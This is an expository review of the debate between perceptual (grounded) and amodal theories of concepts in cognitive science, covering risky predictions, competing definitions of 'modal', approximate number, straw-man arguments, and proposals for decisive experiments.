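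A successful prediction supports a theory because the theory would have lost support if the prediction had failed. Suppose the perceptual view gives an 80 per cent chance that people will slow down when they switch between senses, and a 20 per cent chance that they won't. An amodal theory that could explain either result might give each a 50 per cent chance. If people slow down, the result favours the perceptual view by 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6 to 1. If they don't, it favours the amodal theory by 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5 to 1. Making the prediction in advance is the best evidence that supporters of the perceptual view accepted that risk.

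Amodal theorists can accept all of this. By the same principle, the perceptual view loses support when its predictions fail, as they did for the orientation effect and the action-sentence compatibility effect, neither of which appeared in the largest studies. The principle also weakens Barsalou's complaint that the amodal view wins by default. In the example, the amodal theory gains support when its rival's prediction fails, even though it made no prediction itself. However, any other theory that allowed for either result would gain just as much, including one with Barsalou's multimodal compressions. Amodal theorists have to make risky predictions of their own to gain more support than that.

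### What counts as modal?

Predictions about modal representations are hard to test when researchers mean different things by "amodal". According to Barsalou, the neuroscientist Alex Martin has been asking colleagues how they use the word, and most mean "multimodal" (involving several senses).

*An analysis of conceptual ambiguities in the debate* (Raia, 2023) examines three criteria for calling a representation modal: it responds to only one kind of input, it resembles what it represents, or it is in a perceptual part of the brain. The same representation can be modal by one criterion but not by another, as is the case for approximate number.

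People can see that a tray holds about twenty cups without counting. Infants, monkeys, rats and pigeons have a similar ability. Accuracy depends on the ratio between two numbers, so 10 and 20 are easier to tell apart than 20 and 30. People can also estimate the number of tones in a sequence, and they are not noticeably slower at adding tones to dots than dots to dots.

This ability is amodal if we judge it by its input, because it works equally well for sights and sounds. Machery considers the ability good evidence for amodal representations. But this criterion would make nearly every concept amodal. Even a concept of a colour responds to more than one kind of input, since someone can think of yellow because she sees a lemon or because she hears the word "yellow". A looser criterion, which counts anything that responds to the senses as modal, would make all of a person's concepts modal, because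 all her information arrives through her senses.

Approximate number looks modal when judged by resemblance, but resemblance to the world isn't enough to make something perceptual. The needle of a petrol gauge moves with the level of the fuel, for example, even though a car has no senses. Two models of approximate number show the resemblance. In one, by Warren Meck and Russell Church, each item adds a pulse to a running total. In the other, by Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, each item activates roughly the same number of neurons, and other neurons add up the activity. In both models, twenty items produce a larger response than ten, whereas the word "twenty" is not larger than the word "ten" in any relevant way.

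Barsalou's definition avoids this problem because it mainly requires a record to resemble the *perceptual state* that produced it. Raia points out that this makes the definition a criterion about the brain, since researchers would have to find out whether the record uses the same neural systems as perception.

The intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, is the brain area most closely associated with approximate number. In monkeys, the corresponding area contains neurons that respond to particular numbers of things, much as neurons in the visual system respond to edges or faces. The philosopher Max Jones suggests that the area may be a perceptual system for number. Dehaene calls it amodal, though he also writes of a "number sense". Researchers have to decide whether the area is perceptual before they can use it to show whether number concepts are. For this reason, Raia calls it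 circular to classify concepts by brain area.

Unclear boundaries also let both sides explain away inconvenient evidence. Machery's *offloading hypothesis* is that concepts are amodal, but people use perceptual representations for some tasks, perhaps because the concept lacks the necessary detail. Markus Kiefer and Pulvermüller instead place concepts in sensory and motor areas, and suggest that the anterior temporal lobes only help to coordinate them. Raia objects that both proposals arbitrarily assign some of the brain activity a supporting role. Machery defines concepts as knowledge that people use by default, so if someone always calls up a visual record to compare the colours of lemons and limes, it is hard to see why he should exclude that record from the concept. He could reply that people use such records only in some contexts, but he would need evidence that what they use by default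 is amodal.

The two sides may not be answering the same question. Machery and Mahon say the dispute is about format. In 2016 Barsalou wrote that researchers like him had mostly asked whether thinking reuses the brain's perceptual systems, whatever format those systems have. Suppose thinking about lemons reuses part of the visual system, but that part works with something like a list of features. Barsalou could count this as a success for his theory, and Mahon could count it as one for the amodal view.

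Raia would include every brain area that contributes to conceptual processing, and ask how much each contributes and how perceptual it is. This would stop both sides from dismissing evidence by definition. But it would require a scale for how perceptual an area is, and some evidence is hard to place on one. Approximate number, for example, depends on ratios, like much of perception, but also works across the senses, and it is not obvious how to weigh these two facts. The yes-or-no question of whether the brain contains any symbols as arbitrary as words would also remain.

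### Arguing with extreme versions

Some of the disagreement is about views that few people hold. Leshinskaya and Caramazza listed Barsalou among those who reduce concepts entirely to sensory and motor representations. He replied that he had long given a role to internal states and language, and correctly pointed out that the passage they quoted says only that knowledge is "grounded in the modalities". Barsalou also said that Mahon had made the opposite mistake by reading amodal symbols into his own theory of perceptual symbols. Mahon found them in the convergence zones, where Barsalou says neurons hold compressed records of experience.

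In *The poverty of embodied cognition*, Goldinger, Papesh and colleagues (2016) criticise embodied cognition as a whole. They describe a young woman who, one morning, remembers a meeting, walks her dog, and notices that someone has removed a sandwich wrapper that interested the dog the day before. They argue that the principles of embodied cognition can't plausibly explain any of this, and are either too vague to use or too obvious to be informative. Everyone agrees, for instance, that a person can't see an object without pointing her eyes at it.

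Barsalou complains that Goldinger and colleagues accuse his field of trying to replace standard theories of cognition, when it aims to complement them. The complaint is only partly fair. Goldinger and colleagues place his theory at the "mild" end of a range, and cite other researchers who do want to do without mental representations. But their example of a woman who notices that a wrapper has gone from the pavement works much better against those researchers than against Barsalou. To notice the change, she needs some record of yesterday's pavement, and Barsalou's theory is largely about such records.

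Amodal theorists also have grounds to complain that their views are misdescribed. Barsalou says his critics think concepts can operate alone and don't depend crucially on sensory and motor systems. That understates how much Mahon and Caramazza think sensory information enriches a concept.

The Psychonomic Society's *From #symbodiment to Radical Embodied Cognition*, a commentary on the collection of articles that Barsalou reviewed, finds the two approaches quite similar in many respects. Describing them as more extreme than they are has probably wasted a good deal of effort, since refuting an extreme view doesn't refute the moderate one. Correcting the descriptions wouldn't end the dispute, though, because the moderate versions are more alike than the extreme ones, which makes it harder to find an experiment for which they predict different results.

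### Too many names and too few tests

Even theorists on the same side rarely test their ideas against one another. Friedrich and colleagues make this criticism of grounded cognition, where the two most cited theories date from 1999 and 1980. The older is *conceptual metaphor theory*, the idea that people understand abstract things through concrete ones, for example by thinking of love as a journey.

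Friedrich and colleagues attribute part of the problem to inconsistent names. Barsalou's theory and its close relatives appear as "perceptual symbol systems", "situated conceptualization" and "situated simulation", while "simulation" also refers to separate theories of how people predict the movement of objects or understand one another. Many experimenters cite "embodied cognition" in general rather than a specific theory, so their results can't clearly support or contradict any one theory. Others cite whichever theory seems useful. Researchers have used the action-sentence compatibility effect to support perceptual symbols, conceptual metaphors and a third theory based on action.

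As a remedy, Friedrich and colleagues propose a *minimalist account* that keeps only two mechanisms, simulation and metaphor. Researchers could accept these and then test more detailed claims one at a time. For example, they could estimate how often abstract concepts depend on metaphor from people's ratings of how strongly words relate to each sense.

Agreed terms and basic descriptive work of this kind would help. But such ratings may not measure metaphor, since people might associate justice with sight only because they have seen courtrooms on television.

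The reasons for choosing these two mechanisms are also weak. Friedrich and colleagues cite a Google Scholar search that finds "simulation" alongside embodied or grounded cognition 230,000 times and "metaphor" 544,000 times. These counts measure how often researchers write about the two ideas, which is not evidence that people's minds work that way. Friedrich and colleagues also argue that both are natural categories, like water, because their definitions have clear boundaries. But a clear definition does not make a category natural, since "bachelor" has a fairly clear one and is not usually considered a natural category.

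A deliberately vague account is also hard to refute. Friedrich and colleagues want more attempts at falsification, yet they treat the failure to replicate the action-sentence effect mainly as a sign that researchers don't know enough about when it occurs. That may be true, but supporters of almost any theory could say the same after a failed prediction. Because the account assumes that concepts depend on simulation, it can organise research among people who already accept that assumption, but it can't settle their dispute with amodal theorists.

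### Proposals for a decisive test

In 2007 Machery suggested that each side develop a detailed theory of one particular task, so that the two theories predict different results. Barsalou also wants amodal theorists to explain how their symbols work and what follows from them. Friedrich and colleagues recommend experiments that test rival hypotheses directly against each other, and adversarial collaborations, in which opponents plan a study together.

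Some experiments have partly tested the two views against each other. Louwerse and Connell compared word patterns with simulation as explanations, but their results were weak. The 18-laboratory study of the action-sentence effect was a serious test of one prediction of the perceptual view, but it did not test the amodal view, which could have explained either result.

A decisive test would need results that could count against either theory, and colour might provide one. Suppose an amodal theorist proposes that people store the colours of tomatoes, bricks and cherries with the single symbol RED. The three colours should then produce equally similar patterns of activity in the brain areas that hold this knowledge. If people store perceptual records instead, closer shades should produce more similar patterns. The amodal theorist would have to say beforehand which symbols there are, because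 Anderson's argument allows her to add symbols for particular shades after seeing the results. The perceptual theorist would have to say beforehand which brain areas count as perceptual, and accept that finding no differences between the shades there would count against the perceptual theory.
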